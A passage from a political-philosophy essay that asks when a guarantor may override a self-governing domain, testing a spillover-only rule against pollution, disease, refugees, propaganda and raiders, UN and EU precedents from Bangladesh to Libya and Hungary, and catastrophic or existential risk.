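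An effect is spillover harm if it sets back an interest that does not depend on outsiders' opinions of the domain, and if it breaches a claim that the guarantor would enforce against anyone. A guarantor that finds such harm must still ask how serious it is and whether stopping it requires entering the domain.

### Pollution, disease and lost sales

Pollution passes this test most easily. If a smelter's fumes kill the wheat on neighbouring farms, the farmers lose their crop whatever they think of the people who run the smelter. Serious pollution is therefore a ground for an override.

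Disease is a slightly harder case, because nobody in the society without medicine created the measles virus. But its members decide whether to travel while infectious, and measles makes an outsider ill whatever she thinks of faith healing. Most outsiders can protect themselves with vaccines, but some babies are too young for the measles vaccine, and some people's immune systems are too weak for it. Disease is a ground for overriding the society when it is likely to reach people who cannot readily protect themselves.

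Lost sales are not a ground for overriding a domain. Suppose that a domain makes steel so cheaply that five foreign mills close and 10,000 people lose their jobs. This may hurt outsiders more than a little smoke would, but nobody has a claim to keep their customers. Mill includes falsehood and duplicity among the acts that injure others, so counterfeiting a neighbour's banknotes would count as harm. If the steel is cheap because slaves make it, the slaves have the real complaint. The foreign steelworkers may call the competition unfair, but their governments can put a tariff on the steel.

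Outsiders can also lose money because a domain stops doing something. Mill's follower John Morley did not want to count an act's "indirect and negative consequences", such as the useful things the agent neglects to do meanwhile. Saunders mentions Wollheim's related worry that if we count what people would otherwise have done for others, purely self-regarding acts stop being self-regarding. If all 10 million members of a domain gave up beer, foreign brewers would lose a market, but that would give no one a reason to invade.

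### Refugees

Walzer writes that India could have justified its 1971 intervention in East Pakistan by pointing to the millions of refugees as easily as to the tens of thousands of murders. Refugee flows impose costs on the receiving country, whether or not the law accepts such flows as a ground for intervention. If 100,000 people escape from the slaveholding society and its neighbours spend 5,000 dollars a year on each of them, the total is 500 million dollars a year.

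Forced flight on a large scale is a ground for an override, because a regime that drives people out burdens its neighbours with the effects of its persecution, much as a factory burdens them with its waste. The neighbours cannot complain merely because people leave, since every domain should let its members leave.

The slaveholders can remove this ground for intervention by locking the border. The neighbours then save 500 million dollars a year, and 100,000 people who would have escaped remain slaves. Under the spillover-only rule, the guarantor would have to treat this as an improvement. The guarantor could also settle the neighbours' complaint by making the slaveholders pay those costs, which would be fairer but would not free any slaves.

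### Bad examples, propaganda and distress

Bad examples should not count as harm to outsiders, because they work through outsiders' own choices. If young people abroad admire the childless society and decide not to have children, their parents and governments can argue with them, but the society has not wronged anyone. Mill gave a weaker reason. He said that if conduct such as drunkenness or gambling really is ruinous, people who see the conduct will also see the ruin, so on the whole the example should do more good than harm. This is optimistic, since smoking looked glamorous for decades before most smokers knew what it did to their lungs.

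The same goes for most propaganda. In 1985, the American judge Frank Easterbrook struck down an Indianapolis ordinance against pornography. As Harcourt recounts, he accepted that pornography harms women, but said that this harm demonstrated its power as speech. That argument may be a poor fit for pornography, but it works well for a radio station that persuades foreigners to despise their own parliament. A guarantor could have grounds to act against a station that deceives listeners by telling them to treat a fever with bleach, or one that aids arson by telling a mob which house to burn. Even then, it should try jamming the signal before bombing the transmitter.

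Distress at what goes on inside a domain is different because outsiders do not choose it. Ten's chapter on The Victorian Web quotes the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who says that a Catholic's mere presence may cause a devout Calvinist as much pain as a blow to the face. Mill gave no weight to dislike. He compared someone offended by another person's opinion to a thief who wants a purse, and did not consider the thief's desire equal to the owner's. Saunders cites Jeremy Waldron's argument that, on Mill's view, people have no interest in avoiding the distress of having their convictions challenged.

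A guarantor has a particular reason to follow Mill, because outsiders far outnumber members. If each of the 8 billion outsiders spends one minute a year upset about a custom, their distress adds up to about 15,000 years annually. A guarantor that counted this distress could justify suppressing almost any unpopular custom among 10 million people.

Outsiders' distress is a poor reason to intervene, even when it is justified. Most outsiders would be appalled to learn that a million people were slaves, but the guarantor could relieve their distress by keeping the news out of the papers, which would do nothing for the slaves. If slavery is a ground for an override, that is because of what happens to the slaves.

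A woman abroad whose brother is one of the slaves has a better complaint. Wollheim's account of self-regarding conduct leaves out effects on other people that arise solely from their moral beliefs, but her loss is not one of these, because she would miss her brother whatever she thought of slavery. Yet she would miss him just as much if he had freely joined a silent monastery, and she would have no claim against the monks. Her complaint is that somebody took him, so it depends on the wrong done to him.

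### Sheltering raiders

Suppose 300 raiders live in the hills of a domain and cross the border every month to rob and kill. If the government sends them, the domain is plainly harming outsiders. The case is less clear if the government merely lets them stay.

Mill would compel a bystander to save a life, but he thinks compulsion calls for much more caution when people fail to prevent harm than when they cause it. He also thinks someone who selfishly fails to defend others from injury deserves moral condemnation and, in grave cases, punishment. A guarantor that applied this idea without limit could punish a domain for staying out of any foreign war.

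Sheltering raiders is a special kind of failure to prevent harm because of the guarantor's promise. Without the promise, the neighbours could have defended themselves by chasing the raiders into the hills. A domain that benefits from it should therefore either police the hills or let someone else do so. A domain that refuses to send rice to a foreign famine has not used the promise in this way, unless hungry people already had a right to its rice. (Some philosophers think that they do.)

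The government may also be too weak to stop the raiders. That is not its fault, but the raiders are still killing people, so the guarantor has the same reason to stop them. The guarantor should first offer to help the government, and if that fails, it may attack the camps. The raids would not justify replacing the government or closing the schools.

International law is stricter about entering another country's territory. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors were killed or injured. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and was responsible for failing to warn the ships. But it also held that Albania's failure did not give Britain the right to sweep the channel for mines afterwards without permission, and that Britain had violated Albania's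 sovereignty by doing so.

### How serious must the harm be?

The most famous case about cross-border pollution concerned a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes fumes to injure another country. The rule applied when the case was of "serious consequence" and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal let the smelter stay open but limited its emissions.

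In an earlier 1938 decision in the same case, the tribunal had awarded 78,000 dollars for damage to land. It refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because it considered their losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain to be appraised". A shopkeeper therefore had no claim for selling less to farmers, even though the farmers themselves could claim for crops the fumes had damaged.

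In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. They cover lawful activities that might cause significant harm to other countries through their physical consequences. According to the commission's commentary, the requirement of physical consequences excludes harm from economic or monetary policy, and significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The articles define risk to include a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

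This definition separates the laboratory society from an ordinary hospital that stores blood samples. Suppose the hospital has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of infecting ten outsiders. That averages one infection every hundred years, which is neither likely nor disastrous, so the definition does not cover it. An escape from the laboratory is no more likely, but it would kill 80 million people. The articles do not specify how likely a disaster must be to count, which matters greatly when the disaster would be worldwide.

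Harm that many countries cause together is harder to attribute to any one of them. In July 2025, after a campaign led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu, the International Court of Justice held unanimously in an advisory opinion that states have a duty to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to act on greenhouse gas emissions, for example by subsidising fossil fuels, may be committing an internationally wrongful act.

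The court did not accept that the number of polluters excuses each of them, and it noted that scientists can estimate each state's contribution. But a state that wants compensation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its own injury. By the same reasoning, a domain that emits far more than its fair share gives outsiders a valid complaint, though it might say that its share of the world's total is too small to harm anybody. An invasion would still be absurd. A domain of 10 million people with average emissions per person produces about one part in 800 of the world's total, so even ending its emissions completely would barely reduce that total. If the domain emitted ten times the average per person, nearly 99 percent of the world's emissions would still continue.

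These rulings and articles require states to assess risks, warn their neighbours, negotiate, take precautions or pay for damage, but none authorises force. These demands are mild, so it makes sense that fairly modest harm can trigger them. A guarantor could treat significant harm as enough to demand that the domain clean up or pay, and reserve overrides for much more serious harm and for credible risks of disaster.

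### Stopping harm at the border

Even very serious spillover harm does not justify action inside a domain if the guarantor can stop the harm at the border without an unreasonable burden. The ground for acting is the harm to outsiders, so the guarantor has no ground to enter once they are safe. This follows partly from the requirement that force be necessary, but the spillover-only rule makes that requirement stricter. Suppose a guarantor could protect outsiders equally well with a quarantine or by vaccinating everyone inside by force, and that vaccination would also save many of the domain's children. Someone who counted the children's lives might prefer vaccination, but a defender of the rule cannot use those lives as a reason to go in.

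Imagine a measles epidemic in the society without medicine. Two thousand people leave each week, and 1 in 200 is infected, so ten infected travellers arrive among outsiders each week, or 520 a year. Where nobody is immune, someone with measles infects about 15 others. If 95 percent of outsiders are immune, each case leads on average to 0.75 new ones, each of those to another 0.75, and so on. The total is three further cases for each infected traveller, or 1,560 a year among outsiders. If measles kills one in every 1,000 outsiders it infects, about three outsiders will die every two years.

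The guarantor builds a quarantine station just outside the border and holds each traveller for three weeks, long enough for nearly all infections to become apparent. With 2,000 arrivals a week, it needs 6,000 beds. If the station still misses 2 percent of infected travellers, about ten a year will get through. They will cause about 31 further cases a year and one death roughly every thirty years. This risk is far too small to justify sending soldiers from house to house with vaccines.

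The quarantine does not protect the children inside. If measles kills one in 100 of the 125,000 born each year, 1,250 die annually. A guarantor that went in to save them could not claim to be acting for the neighbours, whom the quarantine already protects.

If the neighbours pay for the quarantine beds, the society's refusal of vaccines still costs them money, so the guarantor could reasonably bill the society. The guarantor could also let people skip quarantine if they accept vaccination well before they travel. If the society refused to pay, the neighbours would have a further complaint, but the guarantor could collect the money through a tax on trade.

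The guarantor could prevent the last 31 cases by closing the border completely, but then nobody could leave, and members who wanted medicine couldn't get it. Accepting a few more cases of measles among outsiders seems better than imprisoning 10 million people. Travellers should therefore be free to go after their three weeks.

Containment works less well for other diseases. If symptoms took six months to appear, the station would need 52,000 beds, and many travellers would try to avoid it. If migrating birds carried the infection, no border station would stop it. The guarantor would then have grounds to act inside the domain, though only against the source of the danger. In the laboratory society, it could seize the pathogen and close the laboratory, but it would have no reason to change the marriage laws. It would also have to decide before an escape whether a quarantine would work, because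 it would be too late to close the border once the pathogen had crossed.

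## How states and international bodies have drawn the line

In 1945 the founders of the United Nations wrote something close to the spillover-only rule into its Charter. Governments have massacred their own people many times since, so the UN's record is good evidence of how well such a rule holds when outsiders badly want to break it.

### The Charter's promise

Article 2(7) of the Charter gives the UN no authority to intervene in "matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The one exception is enforcement under Chapter VII, which requires the Security Council to first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council can then impose sanctions or authorise force if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes. States acting without the Council may fight only to defend themselves or each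 other. Nardin (2000) points out in *The Moral Basis of Humanitarian Intervention* that these provisions, taken literally, forbid armed intervention even to protect human rights.

The Council is therefore a kind of guarantor, and each member state is a protected domain. A "threat to the peace" corresponds to spillover harm, but the Charter never defines the term, so the Council decides what counts as one.

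Older European writers allowed much more intervention. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent IV argued that the pope could punish non-Christians anywhere for violating natural law, for example by worshipping idols. He expected Christian rulers to use this as an excuse for conquest, so he insisted that they get papal permission first. Four centuries later, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that any sovereign could punish another for crimes against that ruler's own subjects, if the crimes were "very atrocious and very evident".

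Nardin reads the modern principle of non-intervention as a reaction against this tradition. In the 1670s, Samuel Pufendorf objected that if people could appoint themselves judges of other people's wrongs, anyone could make war on anyone. In the next century, Emer de Vattel warned of wars whose real motives were religious zeal or greed. If Nardin is right, the principle owes much to distrust of interveners, and we might expect it to weaken when an atrocity is so obvious that nobody suspects a pretext.

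### Refugees as the official reason

In March 1971, Pakistan's army began killing civilians in East Pakistan to crush a movement for self-rule. By December, according to India, about ten million people had fled across the Indian border. India armed the guerrillas fighting the army, Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, and India invaded. India won in under two weeks, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

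India's ambassador to the UN, Samar Sen, told the Security Council that India had "the purest of motives" and wanted to rescue the people of East Bengal. He also argued that driving millions of people into a neighbouring country was a form of aggression against it, and he pointed to Pakistan's attacks on Indian territory. Only the rescue argument concerns internal harm. On 7 December, the General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops, so neither the massacres nor the refugees had persuaded most governments that India should fight on.

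Later in the 1970s, Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. *Sovereignty and human rights* lists both among the interventions now widely regarded as justified on humanitarian grounds. At the time, both invaders claimed self-defence, and they had some basis for it because Cambodian troops had attacked across Vietnam's border and Ugandan troops across Tanzania's.

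The Security Council made a similar argument about refugees twenty years after the Bangladesh war. In the spring of 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, Saddam Hussein's forces put down uprisings by Kurds and Shiites. Around 1.5 million Iraqis, most of them Kurds, fled towards Turkey and Iran within days. In Resolution 688, the UN Security Council (1991) condemned the repression, "the consequences of which threaten international peace and security in the region". It named those consequences as cross-border incursions and "a massive flow of refugees towards and across international frontiers".

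The Council recalled Article 2(7) near the start of the resolution and said it was deeply disturbed by the human suffering, but it did not call the suffering a threat to peace. It demanded that Iraq stop the repression "as a contribution to removing the threat", which made it seem that the Kurds' safety mattered mainly for Turkey's sake. Yet by including the word "towards", the Council had already extended the idea of spillover to people who had not crossed a border. Turkey was keeping many of them out, and they were freezing in the mountains on the Iraqi side.

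Even so, the resolution passed with only ten votes, one more than it needed. Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against it, while China and India abstained. The Council did not authorise force, and the resolution does not mention no-fly zones, but the United States, Britain and France cited it when they imposed such zones over Iraq.

Refugees were probably not the only reason the Council acted in 1991, but they may have made a difference. In 1988, Saddam's army killed at least 50,000 Kurds in what it called the Anfal campaign, and the Council passed no resolution about it. Far fewer Kurds escaped abroad that time. The comparison is imperfect, because several powerful governments still preferred Iraq to Iran in 1988, and by 1991 they had just fought a war against Iraq.

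### From consequences to the tragedy itself

The UN Security Council's language changed during 1992, as civil war and famine spread through Somalia. In January, in *Resolution 733* (1992), the Council expressed alarm at the heavy loss of life and said it was aware of the conflict's "consequences on stability and peace in the region". In August, the UN Security Council (1992) referred instead to "the magnitude of the human suffering" and its concern that the situation threatened international peace. By December, militias were looting food meant for starving people. In *Resolution 794* (1992), the Council determined that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" itself, made worse by the obstruction of aid, "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". It authorised a US-led force to use "all necessary means" to protect the delivery of relief.

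In Resolution 794, the Security Council treated the victims' suffering itself as a threat to international peace, without mentioning refugees or danger to Somalia's neighbours. All fifteen members voted for it, including China, India and Zimbabwe, none of which had supported the resolution on Iraq.

They had a special reason to agree, because Somalia's government had collapsed in 1991 and no regime in the capital could claim that outsiders were violating its sovereignty. The Council also noted "urgent calls from Somalia" for help, the kind of plea that Mill had required before outsiders intervened in Utah. It stressed the "unique character" of the situation, apparently so that nobody would treat its decision as a precedent.

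Twenty months later, the Council also called the situation in Haiti unique, and authorised force to remove the soldiers who had overthrown the elected president. The soldiers' supporters were murdering opponents, and many Haitians were fleeing by boat, but the stated aim included restoring the president to office, which goes well beyond stopping a massacre. After accepting internal harm as a reason for force in one extreme case, the Council soon accepted it in a less extreme one.

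Southern Rhodesia is an exception to this history. A white minority there had declared the British colony independent to keep power, and in 1966 the Security Council found a threat to peace, imposed sanctions and authorised Britain to stop oil tankers by force. But Britain was still the legal sovereign and had asked for the measures, so the case was less of a challenge to domestic jurisdiction than it looks.

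The Security Council came to treat more situations as threats to peace, but it still did not reliably intervene to rescue people. In April 1994, as the genocide in Rwanda began, the Council cut its peacekeeping force there to a few hundred soldiers. The killers murdered about 800,000 people in roughly a hundred days. The Council had sufficient grounds to intervene, but its members would not send troops.

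Kosovo presented the opposite problem, since the states willing to intervene had no authority to do so. NATO began bombing Serbia in March 1999 to stop the expulsion of ethnic Albanians. *Sovereignty and human rights* notes that NATO did not ask the Security Council for a vote because China and Russia were certain to use their vetoes. Serbia had driven out about 200,000 people before the bombing, and it sped up the expulsions once the bombing started. When the war ended eleven weeks later, there were roughly 750,000 refugees. They could return after Serbia withdrew.

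### The Responsibility to Protect

The crises in Rwanda and Kosovo led to the commission that produced *The Responsibility to Protect* in 2001. The report's central idea was that sovereignty includes a duty to protect one's own population, and that outsiders may have to step in when a state fails in that duty. Internal harm could therefore justify intervention without being described as harm to neighbouring states.

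The commission limited military force to cases of large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, whether under way or imminent. The loss of life could result from deliberate state action, neglect or inability to act, and the ethnic cleansing could be carried out by killing, expulsion, terror or rape. The commission also required a right intention, the exhaustion of peaceful options, proportionate means and reasonable prospects of success. It excluded systematic racial discrimination and political oppression that stopped short of killing or expulsion, and did not put a number on "large-scale".

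At the UN's 2005 World Summit, governments accepted the idea in a narrower form. They replaced the thresholds with four crimes: genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a state was "manifestly failing" to protect its people from these crimes. They did not adopt the commission's tests for using force, and they left the Security Council veto unchanged.

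The two lists sort the test cases differently. In the society without medicine, 12,500 children die each year because their elders keep doctors out. These deaths might well meet the commission's threshold for large-scale loss of life through neglect, but they probably fall under none of the four crimes, since the elders do not want the children dead. If the masters in the slaveholding society kill few slaves and expel nobody, they may stay below both of the commission's thresholds. Yet the statute of the International Criminal Court lists enslavement as a crime against humanity, which is one of the four crimes. So a guarantor that promised to act only on "atrocities" would have to say which list it meant.

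When governments endorsed the Responsibility to Protect in 2005, they gave up less than its wording suggests. The Security Council acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it still has to find a threat to the peace before it can authorise force. The Responsibility to Protect gives Council members a reason to treat a massacre as such a threat, but does not oblige them to.

### Libya and its aftermath

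In March 2011 the Council used the new language in its decision on Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel-held city of Benghazi. *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (United Nations, 2011) contains the text of Resolution 1973 and a summary of the debate. The Council considered that the attacks on civilians "may amount to crimes against humanity". It authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. The resolution mentions refugees as people who needed help, not as a burden on Tunisia and Egypt.

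Ten members voted in favour and none against. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained, but none of them argued that Gaddafi's treatment of Libyans was Libya's own business. Their objections were mostly about necessity, proportionality and standing. Russia asked who would enforce the measures and what their limits would be. India complained that the Council had very little clear information and had not yet received its own envoy's report. Germany feared large-scale loss of life, and Brazil feared "causing more harm than good to the very same civilians". China insisted on respect for the Charter and on trying peaceful means first, but said it had let the resolution through because of the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union.

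NATO's bombing stopped the advance on Benghazi, but it continued for seven months, until rebels had captured and killed Gaddafi. Critics said that NATO had gone beyond the Council's mandate to protect civilians by helping to overthrow the regime. In 2016, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee largely agreed. It found that the British government had overstated the threat to civilians in Benghazi and that the mission had drifted into "an opportunist policy of regime change".

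The damage to trust showed almost at once. In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that condemned the Syrian government's repression but did not authorise force. Russia's ambassador said that Syria "cannot be considered in the Council separately from the Libyan experience". Brazil proposed that interveners accept a "responsibility while protecting", with clearer limits and closer supervision by the Council. By the UN's estimate, the Syrian war killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years.

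Russia would quite likely have protected the Syrian government even without the intervention in Libya, because Syria was its ally and gave it a naval base. The Council also continued to refer to the responsibility to protect in resolutions on countries such as Mali and South Sudan. Libya seems to have most damaged the Council's willingness to authorise force against a functioning government based on a promise of limited aims. If a guarantor exceeds its stated grounds once, its next override will be harder to justify, even if it would be right.

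The doctrine is still popular as a principle. In 2021, the General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to discuss it every year. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2026) counts 141 states that have spoken in the UN's debates and dialogues on it since 2009. Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025) describes a survey that found broad support among governments and among communities that had suffered violence. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, nevertheless called the doctrine "an unfulfilled promise".

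The July 2026 debate was mostly about prevention. *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* (United Nations, 2026) reports that speakers recommended early warning, fair courts and help for governments that want to prevent atrocities. Luxembourg, speaking for 55 members, warned of a widening gap between the commitment and its consistent application. France and Mexico asked the permanent members to stop using their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, a proposal that 118 states support. Myanmar's delegate said that more than 8,000 people had died and 3.7 million had fled their homes since the 2021 coup, and asked for a Chapter VII resolution.

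Cuba objected that nobody had settled who decides when the doctrine applies, and that powerful states use it as a pretext. The complaint is fair, though Cuba has an interest in making it. It is also close to Pufendorf's. The governments of 2005 answered it much as Innocent IV had, by requiring permission from a higher authority. In their case this was the UN Security Council, where five governments can each use a veto to protect themselves and their allies.

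### A guarantor that inspects its members

The European Union can act against a member state over its internal affairs, even if no other country has been harmed. Article 2 of its treaty lists the values that members must share, such as democracy, equality and the rule of law, and Article 7 sets out how to enforce them. In the first stage, four-fifths of the member governments can declare that there is "a clear risk of a serious breach". In the second, all the governments except the accused one can find that a serious and persistent breach exists. A large enough majority can then suspend some of the member's rights, including its vote.

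The treaty also obliges the EU to respect its members' national identities. In *Justifying supranational responses to the anti-constitutionalist challenge*, Körtvélyesi and Majtényi (2020) compare a government that defines its national identity in illiberal ways with the illiberal minorities that Kymlicka and others discuss. The comparison is useful, but a member state has chosen to join and may leave, which few members of a minority can do as easily. Article 7 is also much milder than an override, because it takes away some benefits of membership and does not involve sending anyone into the state.

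In 2018, the European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary, then under Viktor Orbán, over issues including judicial independence, corruption and media freedom. The member governments held hearings for years but never suspended Hungary's voting rights. Poland faced a similar case, and because the finding against a country had to be unanimous, Hungary and Poland could each block the finding against the other. Körtvélyesi and Majtényi mention a proposal by the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele to handle the two cases together so that neither country could protect the other.

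The EU put more pressure on Hungary in December 2022 by suspending about 6.3 billion euros in funding. The regulation it used applies only when a breach of the rule of law affects the Union's budget, or seriously risks doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". This is a spillover test, because it protects taxpayers elsewhere. Although the EU has express authority over internal harm, it found it easier to act on harm to outsiders.

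Hungarian voters voted Orbán's party out of power in 2026. In June, the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, and the president of the European Parliament agreed that the Article 7 case against Hungary could close by the autumn (Zádori, 2026, *Végleg lezárulhat a csörte az Európai Parlament és Magyarország között*). By September, Euronews expected a final decision in early 2027 (Euronews, 2026, *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary*).

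People who follow the case disagree about whether Hungary has done enough. The EPP Group, which is the Parliament's largest and includes Magyar's party, argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer breaches the EU's values. In the HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values* (2026), seven Hungarian civil society organisations welcome important reforms but call them "far from comprehensive". In *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny*, Euronews (2026) reported on 7 December that Socialist members were demanding further reforms and that the case had become entangled in negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle.

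Whether Hungary's judges are independent has nothing to do with who gets which post in Brussels. The EU has courts, inspectors and a free press watching it, so if party interests can affect its judgment of a member's internal affairs, they can surely affect the judgment of a less open guarantor. The EU also seems to have concluded that it should settle such matters earlier. On the same day, Euronews (2026) reported in *EU nears deal on 'anti-Orbán' safeguards for future members* that the EU was close to agreeing on protections that would apply to future members.

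### What precedents can prove

Governments choose their official reasons for an audience. We can therefore infer from Sen's arguments in 1971 which reasons he thought other governments might accept, but not how much India cared about the refugees, the massacres or the chance to split a rival in two. Judged by the reasons governments offer, the spillover-only rule has lost support. In 1991, the Council still described the repression of the Kurds as a danger to the region, but by 2011 even the governments that abstained on Libya did not claim that a massacre was a domestic matter.

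Defenders of the rule can reply, with some truth, that governments stretched it because they still felt bound by it. But when the Council calls a famine a threat to international peace, a government can no longer tell from that phrase what it must avoid doing to stay safe from intervention. A society might be better protected by a promise with a narrow, written exception for massacre and enslavement than by an absolute promise that the guarantor will reinterpret in the first emergency. Haiti is a reason to write the exception down, since the Council's unwritten exception expanded within two years.

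The precedents are also a biased sample. Iraq had just lost a war, Somalia had no government, and Libya had few allies. The Council has never authorised force against a permanent member, which could veto the attempt. It backed force against North Korea, a close Soviet ally, in 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings and so cast no veto. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how a guarantor would behave if it could override any society at no risk to itself.

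These precedents cannot settle whether the rule is just. The 104 governments that told India to stop may have been wrong, and so may the ten that voted to bomb Libya. Nardin recalls that jurists long considered slavery lawful under the law of nations simply because so many nations practised it. Precedent could have helped enslaved people predict that foreign armies were unlikely to intervene, but it could not have established whether those armies should.

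## Where existential risk falls

No intervention in the UN's history has aimed to stop a society from destroying the human race, so precedent is little help with the largest harm a guarantor might face. Philosophers call this kind of harm an existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, who popularized the idea in 2002, meant an event that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) quotes Toby Ord's shorter definition, that an existential risk threatens "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

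Extinction is the plainest example of an existential catastrophe. A collapse from which nobody could ever rebuild, or a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, would also count. A war that killed half the world's people would be the worst thing that had ever happened, but it would not count if the survivors' descendants recovered.

Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, notes that philosophers use the word "humanity" to mean many different things. If conscious machines replaced us and flourished, someone who takes "humanity" to mean the biological species would call this extinction, but on Bostrom's wording it might not be a catastrophe.

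Spillover harm is harm to people outside a society's border. A catastrophe is existential because of its size and permanence, wherever its victims live, so it may or may not be spillover harm. A society might endanger everybody, or it might destroy only itself. The protected domain might also be the whole of humanity, with a guarantor that is not human.

### A society that endangers everyone

Suppose the laboratory society now keeps a worse pathogen, which each year has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping and killing everyone on earth. With 8 billion outsiders at risk, that is 80,000 expected deaths among them a year, so under the spillover-only rule the guarantor may well have a ground to close the laboratory. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, on which some future technology might let a small group devastate civilisation, generalises this case. Proposals to ban the building of rival superintelligences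 rest on a similar fear.

Now suppose that another government, behind a sealed border, is about to murder 50,000 of its own people. The rule lets the guarantor raid a laboratory that would almost certainly have hurt nobody that year, but gives it no ground to stop murders that are certain to happen. This difference does not depend on 80,000 being more than 50,000, because the rule would still give the guarantor no ground to intervene if the government planned to murder five million. The atrocity exception gives the guarantor a ground in both cases.

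Expected deaths may also be the wrong measure of the laboratory's danger. The original laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 80 million outsiders, so its expected deaths were also 80,000 a year. The philosopher Derek Parfit would have thought the new laboratory far more dangerous. The New York Review of Books recounts his comparison between a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people and one that kills everybody. Parfit guessed that most people see a bigger moral difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because killing the last 1 percent would destroy the whole human future.

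Parfit may be right, but a strict defender of the spillover-only rule cannot simply add the lost future to the 80,000 deaths, because people who never exist cannot suffer a loss.

### Is a risk already a harm?

In most years the laboratory leaks nothing, so it is hard to say what it has done to outsiders, most of whom may never have heard of it. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without him noticing. Beth has plausibly wronged Adam, but several philosophers go further and hold that exposing someone to a risk can itself harm them.

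Claire Finkelstein defended this view in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). Bowen explains it in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (2022) as the view that people want not to be in danger, and anyone who endangers them frustrates that desire. Bowen replies that we usually want to avoid danger only because we want to avoid getting hurt. A man may want snow in the mountains so that he can ski, but if it snows and he never goes skiing, the snow has done him no good. Likewise, if we are endangered but never hurt, our frustrated desire to avoid danger does not make our lives go worse.

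John Oberdiek appeals instead to autonomy, arguing in *The moral significance of risking* (2012) that imposing a risk sets back a person's interest in having safe options to choose from. Someone who hides a trap in a field takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever walks there. Anthony Sebok, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, doubts that a risk the victim never notices reduces autonomy. In Bowen's counterexample, a woman plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate, and the gun does not fire. The housemate was not choosing anything at the time, so it is hard to say which option she lost. Playing Russian roulette with a baby is also plainly a serious matter, even though a baby has no autonomy to lose.

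Bowen's best argument applies to any version of the view that risk is itself a harm. Suppose one person has a 50 percent chance of an electric shock, another has a 25 percent chance of the same shock, and both get it. If risk is a harm, the first person has suffered more harm, because she was in greater danger beforehand. But both seem to have suffered the same harm. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk. Bowen asks why the harm of the risk should disappear just when the danger turns out to be real, and no good answer is obvious.

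If risk were a harm, a guarantor could say that the laboratory has harmed 8 billion people every year, even in years without a leak. By a crude calculation, each person has suffered a hundred-thousandth of a death each year, which adds up to a certain annual harm equal to 80,000 deaths. The guarantor could demand compensation for this even after the laboratory had closed. It is better to say that the laboratory has hurt nobody yet but must stop risking other people's lives.

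The spillover-only rule can still let a guarantor act before anyone dies. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that if only harmful conduct can be a tort or a crime, imposing a merely statistical risk should be neither. But a guarantor aims to prevent deaths, not to judge what the laboratory has already done, and people can prevent deaths that were never certain, as they do when they fence off a cliff. Mill allowed for this in *On Liberty*, where he held that "a definite risk of damage" to someone else takes conduct out of the province of liberty, but that society can bear injuries that are "merely contingent".

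Mill did not say how large a risk has to be before it is definite. The International Law Commission's definition, which covers a low probability of disaster, fits the laboratory better, though it gives no number either. The number matters because nobody can measure the chance of human extinction by counting past extinctions. If the guarantor's experts put the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 and the truth is 1 in 10 million, the laboratory causes 800 expected deaths a year instead of 80,000. A raid that killed 5,000 people would then take more than six years to save as many lives as it took. A guarantor should therefore publish its estimate and let the domain's own scientists challenge it, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

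### How small risks add up

A risk that looks tolerable in one society may be intolerable in a thousand. Suppose that 1,000 domains each have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity over the next century, and that these chances are independent. Each domain has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that all of them avoid it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

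1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

Each domain is 99.9 percent safe. If the guarantor removes the danger from one of them, the total risk falls by less than 0.04 percentage points. That would still save about 3 million lives in expectation among people alive today, but it leaves humanity with a 63 percent chance of disaster. To bring the total below 1 percent, the guarantor would have to hold every domain's risk to about 1 in 100,000 for the century. It cannot do this by raiding the most dangerous domain, because all of them are equally dangerous.

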